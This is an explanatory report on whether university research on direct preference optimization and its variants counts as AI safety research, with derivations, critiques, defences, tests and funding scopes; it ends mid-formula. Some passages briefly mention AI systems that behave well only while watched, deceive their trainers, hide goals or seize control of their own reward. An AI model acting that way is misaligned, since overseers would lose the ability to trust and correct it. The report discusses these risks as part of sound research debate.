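# Does academic research on preference optimization count as AI safety research?

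## What is preference optimization, and why did universities take it up?

Preference optimization trains a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) on comparisons between answers. It comes late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and, usually, to follow instructions by imitating examples. The comparisons shift the model toward the sort of answer that people, or another model standing in for them, rated higher. From 2023 many university groups took up direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of this training that needs relatively little computing power, and commonly called their subject "alignment". AI safety researchers use the same word for a central problem of their own field, which is one reason people disagree about whether the DPO literature is safety research.

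### Preference pairs and RLHF

Preference optimization trains a model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, a chosen answer that an annotator has marked as better and a rejected one. Asked how to clean a car, a model might explain how to wash it in one answer and begin the other by saying that it has no personal experience of cars. Most annotators would choose the first. Such comparisons are appealing in large part because they are often easier to collect than answers written by experts.

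To train on such choices one needs a rule that connects them to the quality of the answers. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and sets the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 at

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

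where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards split the votes evenly. A lead of 1 gives the better answer 73% of the votes and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. DPO depends on this fact.

Before DPO, the standard way to use preference pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three stages:

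1. Supervised fine-tuning. Developers train the model to imitate good answers.
2. Reward modelling. The model from stage one writes pairs of answers, human labellers pick the better of each, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, so that its scores predict those picks under the Bradley-Terry rule.
3. Reinforcement learning. The model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (typically proximal policy optimization, PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable.

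Stage three has a brake built into it. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from stage one. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text like its training data. Without the penalty, the model can also end up repeating a few answers that happen to score well.

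This process takes a lot of compute and is hard to run reliably. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that PPO needs yet another network, a critic that estimates how well an answer is going. A PPO run therefore involves four networks: the model, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. The model also has to keep writing new answers throughout the run, which is slow. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert says that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open in the spring of 2023, and that most of the models then described as "aligned" had only been through stage one.

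### The DPO loss

In May 2023, a Stanford group removed most of that machinery. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed, in a four-step derivation, that developers can combine stages two and three by minimizing a single loss function directly on the preference pairs.

1. The optimal policy. For any reward $r$, the model that maximizes the stage-three objective has a known form:

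   $$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. (The proof rewrites the objective as a KL divergence from this distribution plus a constant. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are the same.) The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which would take far too much computation.

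2. The implied reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

   $$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

3. Substitution into Bradley-Terry. That rule uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is identical for both answers, so it cancels.

4. The loss. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the optimal one, write $y_w$ for the chosen and $y_l$ for the rejected answer, and look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable:

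   $$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", is a fair description. DPO still has a reward, implicit in the log-ratios, which measure how much more or less probable training has made each answer compared with the reference model.

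Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the paper's default. At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the modelled probability that people prefer the chosen answer is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that later the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The model then gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and the rejected answer about a twentieth of the probability that the reference model does. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, so the modelled probability that people prefer the chosen answer rises to σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss falls to −ln 0.62 = 0.47. These fairly large changes in the two answers' probabilities produce only a modest gain. The log-ratios would have to be about 29 apart for the modelled preference to reach 95%.

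What training does with this loss is visible in its gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

with $\hat r$ for the implied reward, leaving out the term that cancels. Each step pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down, and the factor in front decides how hard. In the worked case that factor is σ(−0.5) = 0.38. Had the model ranked the two answers the wrong way round by the same margin, it would be 0.62. Pairs that the model already orders correctly therefore pull less and less. This weighting turns out to be important: when Rafailov and colleagues tried a cruder method that simply raised one probability and lowered the other, the model's summaries of Reddit posts degenerated into the word "when"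 over and over.

The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' log-ratios, so log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss as +2 and −3, even though in the first case the chosen answer has become less probable than it was before training. Researchers call this drop likelihood displacement, and it affects refusals.

The first results were good but small in scale. On the Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. The largest model had 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues left open how the method would behave at larger sizes.

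### Why it suited university budgets

DPO trains a model on existing pairs of answers. For each pair, the software computes the probability of both answers under the model and under a reference model, then takes a gradient step on a loss that fits in four lines of code. DPO needs no reward model or critic, and the model generates no text during training. Because the reference model never changes, the software can compute and save its probabilities before training, which according to Lambert cuts peak memory use by about half.

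This kind of project cost much less. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) reported that training runs on a 7-billion-parameter model typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 graphics processors, which a university cluster may well have. Larger models can still be out of reach. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported that DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model took about seven days on 512 cores of Google's TPU chips, and few academic groups have access to that much hardware.

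Data was as much of an obstacle as compute. Human annotation was expensive and slow, annotators' knowledge was limited, and the public preference datasets of the day were mostly small or confined to narrow tasks. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 do the annotation instead. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and, for each one, collected answers from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then graded all 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason for each grade. Tunstall and colleagues turned the grades into preference pairs by taking the answer with the highest mean grade as the chosen one and picking the rejected one at random from the other three.

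UltraFeedback became training data for a lot of later DPO work. Its preferences are grades given by one company's model, although papers in this literature use the term "human preferences". The four grading criteria include truthfulness and honesty but not harmlessness.

By the end of 2023, a group with a modest cluster could download a base model, a dataset and a training script, change one line of the loss and have a result within a day or so. Lambert, who worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, told a Stanford class in May 2024 that DPO had made it "much easier to get into alignment research". Lambert added on the same slide (Lambert 2024, *Life after DPO*) that people outside industry still lacked the resources, especially human data, to do RLHF as companies do it. Much of the uptake can be explained by how easy the work had become, though researchers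 may also have been concerned about safety.

### From one paper to a crowd of variants

DPO did not become popular immediately. For some months after it came out in May 2023, people were still looking for data and settings that worked, including a learning rate that seemed strangely low (about 5 × 10⁻⁷). A related method, SLiC-HF, had come out slightly earlier but did not catch on, which Lambert attributes to "a combination of luck and effectiveness" in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF.

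Zephyr, which a team at the company Hugging Face released in October 2023, was the first DPO model to attract wide notice. It had 7 billion parameters and was trained without human annotation, yet on one chat benchmark it scored above Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which was ten times its size and had been trained with RLHF. Ivison and colleagues at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington followed in November with Tülu 2. They used the Zephyr recipe nearly unchanged and were surprised to find that it still worked at 70 billion parameters. Companies also adopted the method. Lambert lists Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant of it.

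Then came the variants, most of them in 2024. Four names recur:

- IPO replaces the DPO loss with a squared error that pulls the gap between the two log-ratios toward a fixed target, so that the gap stops growing once it gets there.
- KTO needs no pairs at all and learns from single answers with a label of good or bad.
- ORPO adds a term that favours the chosen answer to the ordinary supervised loss, which folds two training stages into one and removes the reference model.
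- SimPO also drops the reference model, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token so that length counts for less, and requires the chosen answer to win by a set margin.

IPO shows what kind of problem these papers were solving. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and colleagues observed in 2023 that a separately trained reward model restrains learning. DPO removes the reward model, and a model trained with DPO may then become far too certain and always give the same answer. DPO's loss keeps falling as long as the gap widens, while IPO sets a target gap of $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 when $\beta$ = 0.1. The gap in the worked case above is also 5, so IPO would stop there and DPO would keep widening it.

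There were many more, which Liu and colleagues sorted into a taxonomy with four branches: what data a method uses, whether it learns from a fixed dataset or from fresh answers, how it limits drift from the reference model, and which side effects it tries to correct, such as a bias toward long answers. Some of this work plausibly bears on safety or fairness, such as training that protects the preferences of minorities among the annotators. Much of it adjusted the loss to try to improve answers in general.

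Lambert thinks that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data, and that papers kept making minor changes to the loss anyway. He co-wrote both the Zephyr and Tülu 2 papers, so he is unlikely to be biased against this research. *KTO* (2024), which introduced one of the variants, offers a compatible conclusion, that no single loss is best in every setting.

### Where DPO stands now

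DPO is still in use, mostly as one stage among several. The released *Tulu 3* (2024) models, at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Among 2025 models, Lambert finds DPO in SmolLM 3 (July) and Olmo 3 (November), which both applied it to written-out reasoning. Liquid AI's LFM2 used a length-corrected form in November, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, the latest model on his list, combined DPO with another offline method in December.

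DPO comes up much less at the frontier. Reinforcement learning has performed slightly better in several comparisons, and one likely reason is that DPO learns from older answers written by other models or by earlier versions of the same model. Reasoning models gave companies another reason to invest in reinforcement learning, and the large laboratories have the engineers to run it. Lambert calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". He offers this as a hypothesis, and outsiders can't do much better because the leading companies publish little about their training. If he is right, today's academic work on DPO is most directly relevant to small and medium-sized open models.

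### "Academic" and "alignment"

In the phrase "academic alignment research", this report uses "academic" to mean published research with university authors, together with the open models and datasets on which that research builds. This excludes the in-house preference training of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The definition relies on openness rather than employer because dividing the work by employer would split most author lists. Few of the central papers came out of universities alone. The DPO paper comes close, since all six of its authors were at Stanford and only one had a second affiliation. UltraFeedback has authors from Tsinghua University, the University of Illinois and Renmin University, but also from Tencent, Ping An Technology and a start-up. The survey by Liu and colleagues joins three universities with Alibaba, which also helped fund it. Zephyr is a company's work.

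In AI safety, "alignment" means the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The worry is that a capable system could have the wrong goals, and perhaps behave well only while someone is watching. Researchers who worked on that problem had a large part in developing RLHF, because human judgements looked like a way to convey goals that nobody can write down as a formula. The method then proved very good at turning raw language models into pleasant assistants, and that use of it came to be called alignment too.

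In the DPO literature, "alignment" usually has this second, milder sense. Lambert's 2024 slides define it as the "general notion of training a model to mirror user desires", with any loss function. Liu and colleagues speak of human values, by which they mean that output should be helpful, harmless and honest. Tunstall and colleagues call a model unaligned if it does "not respond well to natural prompts". A model can meet that standard and still help a user do serious harm. They wrote that they had aimed to make their own model, Zephyr, helpful and had not considered whether it produced harmful outputs or gave illegal advice.

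## What is the dispute, and what would make research count as safety research?

The double meaning of "alignment" matters because governments and charities pay for alignment research, some students choose it because they worry about dangerous AI, and a growing number of alignment papers looks like a growing effort to make AI safe. If most of the DPO literature has only made chatbots more useful, part of that money, training and reassurance is based on a misunderstanding. Critics believe that it is, while defenders think the critics have too narrow an idea of how safety research gets done.

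### The criticism

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) collects the main arguments for and against working on "alignment" with human preferences. Nine of its twelve authors belonged to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. They called the arguments on both sides "dubious" because they thought verbal reasoning of this kind was a poor guide and that researchers should measure instead. Still, the arguments against are the ones people use to criticise the DPO literature, and the group's own measurements led it to a similar conclusion.

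One argument is that preference optimization often trains competence, because many preference pairs differ mainly in how competent the answers are. If two answers attempt a maths problem and only one gets it right, the annotator picks the correct one, and training on that pair pushes the model toward correct maths without addressing its goals. The aim of satisfying human preferences is also so broad that fully meeting it would require artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as able as a person at most intellectual work.

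Another argument is that the meaning of "alignment" has narrowed twice. Researchers first replaced human values with preferences. They then collected preferences about tasks that businesses care about, such as completing code, summarizing and copy-editing. Ren and colleagues call the result "business alignment". Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, which fit this description fairly well.

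The last argument would apply even if the training worked perfectly, because some preferences are not worth satisfying. People click on things they regret the next day, their stated opinions shift with the wording of the question, and some people want to hurt others. Researchers could instead aim for what people would want if they were fully informed, but nobody knows how to compute that.

*The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in The Gradient about OpenAI and Anthropic, questions the incentives behind alignment work. Its author finds it suspicious that the main alignment methods are so well suited to building products that sell, and thinks the work often becomes "product development in disguise". Companies were asking focus groups which version they preferred long before RLHF. The essay also objects on technical grounds that preference training works at the surface, producing a chatbot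 that sounds good. Training can stop a model from using slurs without removing stereotypes. To illustrate this, the author asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, and both described a shy, studious girl called Mei.

The essay's argument applies only partly to universities. Its author explicitly does not ask academics to stop, and a university group has no product to sell, but academics have other incentives. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an undated guide for researchers, says that most papers in the field are driven by improvement on some benchmark. Ren and colleagues add that researchers may describe ordinary capability gains as safety work because this appeals to grantmakers.

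These critics differ somewhat on whether preference optimization makes models more capable. The competence argument is that it does, while The Gradient's view is that it mostly leaves their underlying capabilities alone. Both may be partly right. According to notes on a guest lecture by DPO co-author Archit Sharma, in Stanford's *Appendix A. Guest Lecture*, preference optimization "changes style and capability". Either way, the criticism works if a more capable or smoother chatbot isn't automatically safer.

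### The defence

The best-known defence came in January 2023, four months before DPO. In it, Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and led its alignment team until the start of 2021, explained why he had thought the work was worth doing and still did.

He starts from the view that the simplest plausible plan for alignment is for people, perhaps with help from AI systems, to evaluate what a model does, and for developers to train the model toward actions that get high evaluations. He never expected this to be enough, because people often can't tell whether an action will turn out well, and a capable system might behave well until misbehaving would benefit it. His ideas for dealing with these problems all involved learning from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought such training was impractical, and they saw no point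 in discussing the deeper problems of a method that nobody could get to work. RLHF was meant to remove this practical objection.

Christiano concludes from this that, as a general rule, researchers should build the basic solution before working on the harder problems. It is difficult to interest anyone in a subtle failure of RLHF when RLHF does not exist and ordinary models misbehave in many obvious ways. A working system also lets researchers check which of the predicted failures really occur. He thinks safety researchers had put too much trust in weak arguments about this.

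His other main point is that more ambitious proposals reuse the same parts. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a person judges who is right. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people to evaluate the work of other AI systems. Both need a way of learning a reward from an overseer whose time is expensive, which is what RLHF provides. The engineers who build it also learn how to turn an idea on paper into a system that runs, and he expects that skill to be useful even for proposals that look nothing like RLHF. (He also answers the charge that RLHF sped up dangerous AI, an effect that he considers small and others consider large.)

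Ren and colleagues' list has three further arguments on this side. The oldest, illustrated by the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, is that a system maximizing an incomplete objective will often push whatever the objective omits to an extreme, so people get what they asked for rather than what they wanted. The second concerns goal misgeneralization, where a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Better abilities don't prevent this and arguably make it worse. The third separates capability, meaning what a system can do, from "aimability", meaning how readily people can direct it. On this view, preference optimization improves aimability, whatever its effect on capability.

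Christiano's rule gives decent support to the original DPO paper but much less to later variants. He was defending work done when nobody had a basic solution for language models, and the original paper made one available to people outside the large companies. By the time the variants arrived, ChatGPT had tens of millions of users and RLHF was standard practice in industry. Christiano remained enthusiastic about some direct improvements to RLHF, including better feedback and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to make the model fail), but a new loss function applied to an old dataset is neither. He also warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment by default.

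### Four tests for safety research

These arguments rely on at least four standards for what counts as safety research. People rarely say which one they mean, and much of the dispute comes from switching between them.

Under the topic test, a paper is safety research if its subject or stated aim is making AI safe, reliable or aligned with human values. University courses often classify research this way. *Lecture 4 Post-Training and Safety Alignment* (Wang, 2025), from a course on safety in generative AI at the University of California, San Diego, presents DPO as one of four popular ways to align a model, alongside RLHF, a version of RLHF with AI-generated feedback, and supervised fine-tuning. The test is quick to apply because reading the abstract is usually enough, but a paper can pass it by using the right words. Ren and colleagues complain of "safety by association", where a paper counts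 as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it, though it would be seen as an ordinary capabilities paper if someone else had.

Ren and colleagues propose the differential-progress test, which counts a technique as safety research if it improves the safety of AI systems disproportionately, compared with their other qualities. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a technique that fails this test as safety research, which can happen without any intent to deceive. They compare AI with computer security, where people can usually tell a faster program from a more secure one. Improvements in safety and general capability are harder to separate in AI, because a more capable model makes fewer accidental mistakes but is also more useful to someone with bad intentions.

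Their definition is verbal. A simple way to write the idea down is

$$\text{differential progress} = \Delta S - b\,\Delta C$$

where $\Delta S$ is the gain in some safety property, $\Delta C$ is the gain in general capability, and $b$ is the amount of safety that normally comes with one unit of capability. Suppose $b$ is 0.5. A larger model that gains 10 points in capability and 5 in safety has made no differential progress, because 5 points is what anyone would have expected. A new training method that gains 4 points in capability and 5 in safety is 3 points ahead of expectation. Where a safety property normally gets worse as models get abler, $b$ is negative, and merely holding that property steady while capability rises counts as progress.

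This test reflects the view that researchers should work on problems that persist or grow with scale, rather than problems that bigger models will fix anyway. So the list of safety topics changes over time, and a technique that counted as safety research in 2022 may no longer count.

Christiano's standard, here the failure test, requires an argument that the work helps with an important way in which AI systems could fail. The method does not matter, nor does a benchmark gain. He named four kinds of work on RLHF that he found especially promising:

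- making models reliable where developers can't train on examples from real use, or where even very rare failures are unacceptable;
- getting correct answers in areas where human overseers can't easily judge the result and nothing else provides feedback;
- fixing clear cases in which a model apparently knows something and doesn't tell us, or knows what we want and does something else, which can include humble cases such as obvious untruths;
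- producing small laboratory versions of the failures that could one day be catastrophic, such as a model that behaves well until it can seize control of its own reward.

The differential-progress test and the failure test conflict fundamentally. Ren and colleagues think that chains of verbal reasoning about what will help are what let capabilities research pass as safety research, and they point to areas where equally plausible arguments led to opposite predictions. But measurement doesn't yet cover every kind of failure. Their own study leaves out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) because those areas had no well-established benchmarks. If safety researchers worked only on what they could already score, they would neglect failures that have not happened yet. Some reliance on argument seems unavoidable, though researchers should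 test their arguments with measurements wherever possible.

Under the contribution test, work counts if it supplies tools, trained people or knowledge that safety research goes on to use, even when it has no safety result of its own. Christiano's points about shared parts and practical skill belong here. So does the advice in *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* that safety researchers should stay close to capabilities work, because knowing the infrastructure speeds up their own experiments and new models bring new ways to attack them. The test's weakness is that almost anything can pass it. Graphics processors have contributed more to safety research than most safety papers have, but people don't generally call chip design safety research. To be useful, the test needs a comparison with the tools, people and findings that safety researchers would have had without the work.

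### One paper, four verdicts

In a hypothetical but typical paper from this literature, a university group alters one term of the DPO loss and trains an 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. The trained model's win rate on a chat benchmark is 43%, compared with 40% for the same model trained on the same data with ordinary DPO. The abstract begins with the claim that aligning language models with human values is essential. The group publishes its code and runs no tests of harmful behaviour.

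The paper passes the topic test, at least judging by its first sentence. A stricter reader might look for the purpose of the research, which the experiments suggest was to produce better answers.

The paper does not pass the differential-progress test. The group reported a gain on a benchmark of general answer quality, which Ren and colleagues found to move largely with capability, and it measured nothing that could go in the formula as $\Delta S$. This doesn't prove that the paper is capabilities research, because the three-point gain could come from longer answers or a more agreeable style. Ren and colleagues' finding also comes from comparing many different models, so it may not apply to two versions of one model. They encounter the same problem with the Brier score, which measures how good a model's probability estimates are. Across models it mostly tracks accuracy, but on a single model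 it may fairly compare two methods of calibration, which means matching a model's confidence to how often it is right. In principle, a chat benchmark could likewise pick up some improvement in "aim" when the base model stays fixed, but the group would need more than a win rate to show that.

The failure test depends on the paper's argument linking the new loss to an important failure, a part many readers skip. As described, the paper has no such argument, so it does not count. If the group had instead changed the same term to keep likelihood displacement from making models stop refusing dangerous requests, and had tested refusals to support that argument, the paper would have a good claim, even with the same equation and the same three points.

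Nobody can apply the contribution test on the day a paper is published. The paper contributes something if another group later uses its code to study sycophancy, or if the student who wrote the code goes on to work on oversight of AI systems. Any single variant seems unlikely to contribute, because people who want to run such experiments could already run them with DPO or one of several alternatives.

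So the same paper counts as safety research if judged by its topic, but not if judged by differential progress or by its argument, and it may or may not end up contributing to safety. Two people could agree on every fact about the paper and still disagree about whether to call it safetywashing or alignment research.

### A paper and a literature

Critics usually say that most of this research did nothing for safety, while defenders usually say that some of it helped, and both can be right. If 190 out of 200 papers adjusted the loss to win on a chat benchmark, and the other 10 explained why models flatter their users or why training too hard on a reward backfires, then the typical paper is not safety research, but safety researchers still learned something from the literature.

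The share of relevant papers is the right figure for someone who wants to know what "alignment paper" means on a CV, or how fast the safety field is growing. A funder looking back at the whole programme would care more about the total benefit, minus any harm and minus the good the same people could have done otherwise. A few very good papers can be enough to make that total positive, but small harms shared by many papers can make it negative. For example, a hundred methods that each make chatbots slightly more useful might do harm together, even if no single one did noticeable damage.

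Training libraries and public preference datasets improve through many small contributions, most of which would fail any test on their own. The contribution test is therefore much better for judging a whole literature than a single paper. The failure test works better on a single paper, because a literature doesn't have one argument. The differential progress test can be applied to both, but it requires adding up effects on safety and capability that most of the papers never measured.

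The answer also depends on which papers count as preference optimization research. A defender who includes every study of sycophancy that happened to train a model with DPO will find a lot of safety research, while a critic who includes only papers proposing a new loss will find little.

### Where surveys and funders draw the line

Recent surveys and funding calls give no single answer, but introductory material tends to include preference optimization and describe it as having uses beyond safety. Wang tells students that DPO and related methods are "not just for safety" and also improve instruction-following and reasoning. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* lists DPO, IPO and KTO among topics that advance both capabilities and alignment.

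The most detailed survey of the field is a yearly review by the research group Arb Research, whose third edition covers December 2024 to November 2025. Arb Research defines AI safety as technical work "intended to prevent future cognitive systems from having large unintended negative effects". This is a version of the topic test that classifies work by its purpose instead of its subject. The definition covers both instruction-following and value alignment, and the review has a category, "iterative alignment", for nudging models by optimizing their output. Preference optimization fits that description. Arb Research estimates that over 500 full-time workers do such work "in some sense", mostly in companies' post-training teams, and calls the effort enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious.

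*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 16 outputs on iterative alignment after pre-training, compared with 22 on AI control (getting useful work safely out of models that may be hostile) and 57 on attacking current models to see how they fail. Adding its 8 entries on synthetic data and 5 on data quality brings the area where most preference optimization would fall to 29 of roughly 800 links, under 4%, so the review can include few of the DPO variants. Part of the reason may be that the search looked for "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in titles and abstracts, and so could miss a paper that mentions only alignment with human preferences. The review is also rough by its own account, with about two hours spent on each entry. One reader whose group it covered commented that the titles listed for the group's work were invented.

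The list of assumptions that Arb Research attaches to iterative alignment is more useful than the count. This work leads to safe AI if, among other things, progress stays smooth, models find it hard to deceive their trainers without practice, and training a model toward what we want also keeps it away from what we don't want. Someone who accepts these assumptions can reasonably see better preference training as a direct contribution to safety, while someone who expects capable models to hide their goals will see it as a superficial improvement. They may read the same papers and apply the same failure test but still disagree because they expect different failures.

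Funders define safety research by the problem it addresses. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, an international fund that started with £15 million and that UK AISI now puts at over £27 million, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the backers. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* describes the aim broadly, as making sure that powerful AI systems "reliably act as we intend them to, without unintended or harmful behaviours". A researcher could claim that almost any DPO paper serves that aim. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets a narrower scope. Projects should help either to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if the systems attempt them, or to design systems that don't attempt them. The scope doesn't include or exclude any training method by name. A study of how preference training teaches a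 model to deceive its overseers would seem to qualify, while a study that only reports a three-point gain on a chat benchmark would not.

Two further conditions count against routine DPO work. The Alignment Project says that it deliberately concentrates on areas the safety community underrates. UK AISI also has a separate Challenge Fund, which pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project, and it wants those projects to have clear pathways to impact and to be research that would not happen without the money. Work on a method as cheap as DPO has trouble meeting that last requirement. FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) is weak evidence against counting such work as safety research. It summarizes talks to over 300 researchers on safety cases, control, cybersecurity, interpretability, benchmarks and governance, and does not mention preference optimization.

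Public funders don't always separate safety from usefulness. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that one reason the British government gave for the Alignment Project when it was announced was that solving alignment would remove a large barrier to the adoption of AI. UK AISI notes that many of the project's questions concern scalable oversight and debate, which are ways to supervise AI systems on work that people can't easily check. These are close to the proposals that Christiano said would build on RLHF. However, Ren and colleagues group scalable oversight with preference alignment as areas whose usual benchmarks mostly measure capability, so one of the fund's main interests would also struggle to pass the differential-progress test with the benchmarks they examined.

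## What did the papers measure?

Critics say that most preference optimization research was about chat quality, which is a claim about what the papers tested. Many groups ran nearly the same experiment, so it is easy to establish what a typical paper measured, but harder to say how many papers measured nothing else.

### The usual experiment

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, ran a particularly clear version. They worked at Princeton University and the University of Virginia, and their method caught on. *MDPO* (2025), a paper about mathematical reasoning, calls SimPO "one of the most popular preference optimization methods". The experiment has five steps:

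1. Pick a small open model. Meng and colleagues used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and added Gemma 2 9B for their strongest result.
2. Make sure that it can follow instructions. In what they call the Base setting, they fine-tuned the raw model on a public set of chat conversations, as the Zephyr team had done. In the Instruct setting, they started from the chat version that the company had already released.
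3. Get preference pairs. The Base models trained on UltraFeedback as it stood. For the Instruct models, the researchers kept only UltraFeedback's prompts, had the model write five new answers to each, and used a separate ranking model to pick the best and worst as chosen and rejected.
4. Train one copy of the model with each method. SimPO's rivals were DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO and four others.
5. Score every copy on three chat benchmarks (AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench) and put the scores in a table.

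This is a sensible way to compare loss functions because the model and data stay the same within each setting, so a difference in scores should come from the loss. The main danger is careless tuning, because a new method will look good next to DPO with the wrong learning rate. Meng and colleagues thought that earlier papers had underestimated this problem, and they tuned each competing method separately.

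Their own change to the loss was small. DPO's log-ratios compare the model with the reference model, but what matters when a model writes is roughly the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of one). The two can disagree. After DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO therefore trains on the average directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)\Big]$$

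Here $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and the rejected answer, and $\gamma$ is the required margin. Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens with an average of −1.0, and the rejected one has 50 tokens with an average of −1.3. The rejected answer has the higher total (−65 against −100) because it is shorter, but the chosen answer has the higher average, by 0.3. With $\beta$ = 2 and $\gamma$ = 1, the value inside $\sigma$ is 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4. The chosen answer's scaled lead is still below the margin, so training continues to widen it.

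This formula doesn't depend on what the answers are about. A model trained with SimPO could learn to write tidier travel advice or to refuse dangerous requests, depending on the preference pairs used.

### How the benchmarks work

All three benchmarks use an LLM judge, usually a version of GPT-4.

| Benchmark | Questions | Compared with | Score | Approximate cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
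| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 single instructions | GPT-4 Turbo's answers | win rate, raw and length-controlled | $10 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 single prompts | answers from an early GPT-4 | win rate | $20 |
| MT-Bench | 80 questions with a follow-up each | nothing | grade from 1 to 10 | $10 |

AlpacaEval takes its name from Alpaca, an early Stanford chatbot, and its instructions are meant to resemble what people typed into Alpaca's public demo. For each one, the judge sees the answer of the model under test beside GPT-4 Turbo's and gives a probability that the first is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage:

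$$\text{win rate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(z_m, z_b, x)\big]$$

where $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$ to instruction $x$, and $f$ is the judge's probability. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself by definition.

The judge tended to pick longer answers, so developers could raise their models' scores by making answers longer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by changing only how much detail they asked GPT-4 Turbo for. Its win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

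Their correction is a statistical estimate of what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's past decisions:

$$q = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

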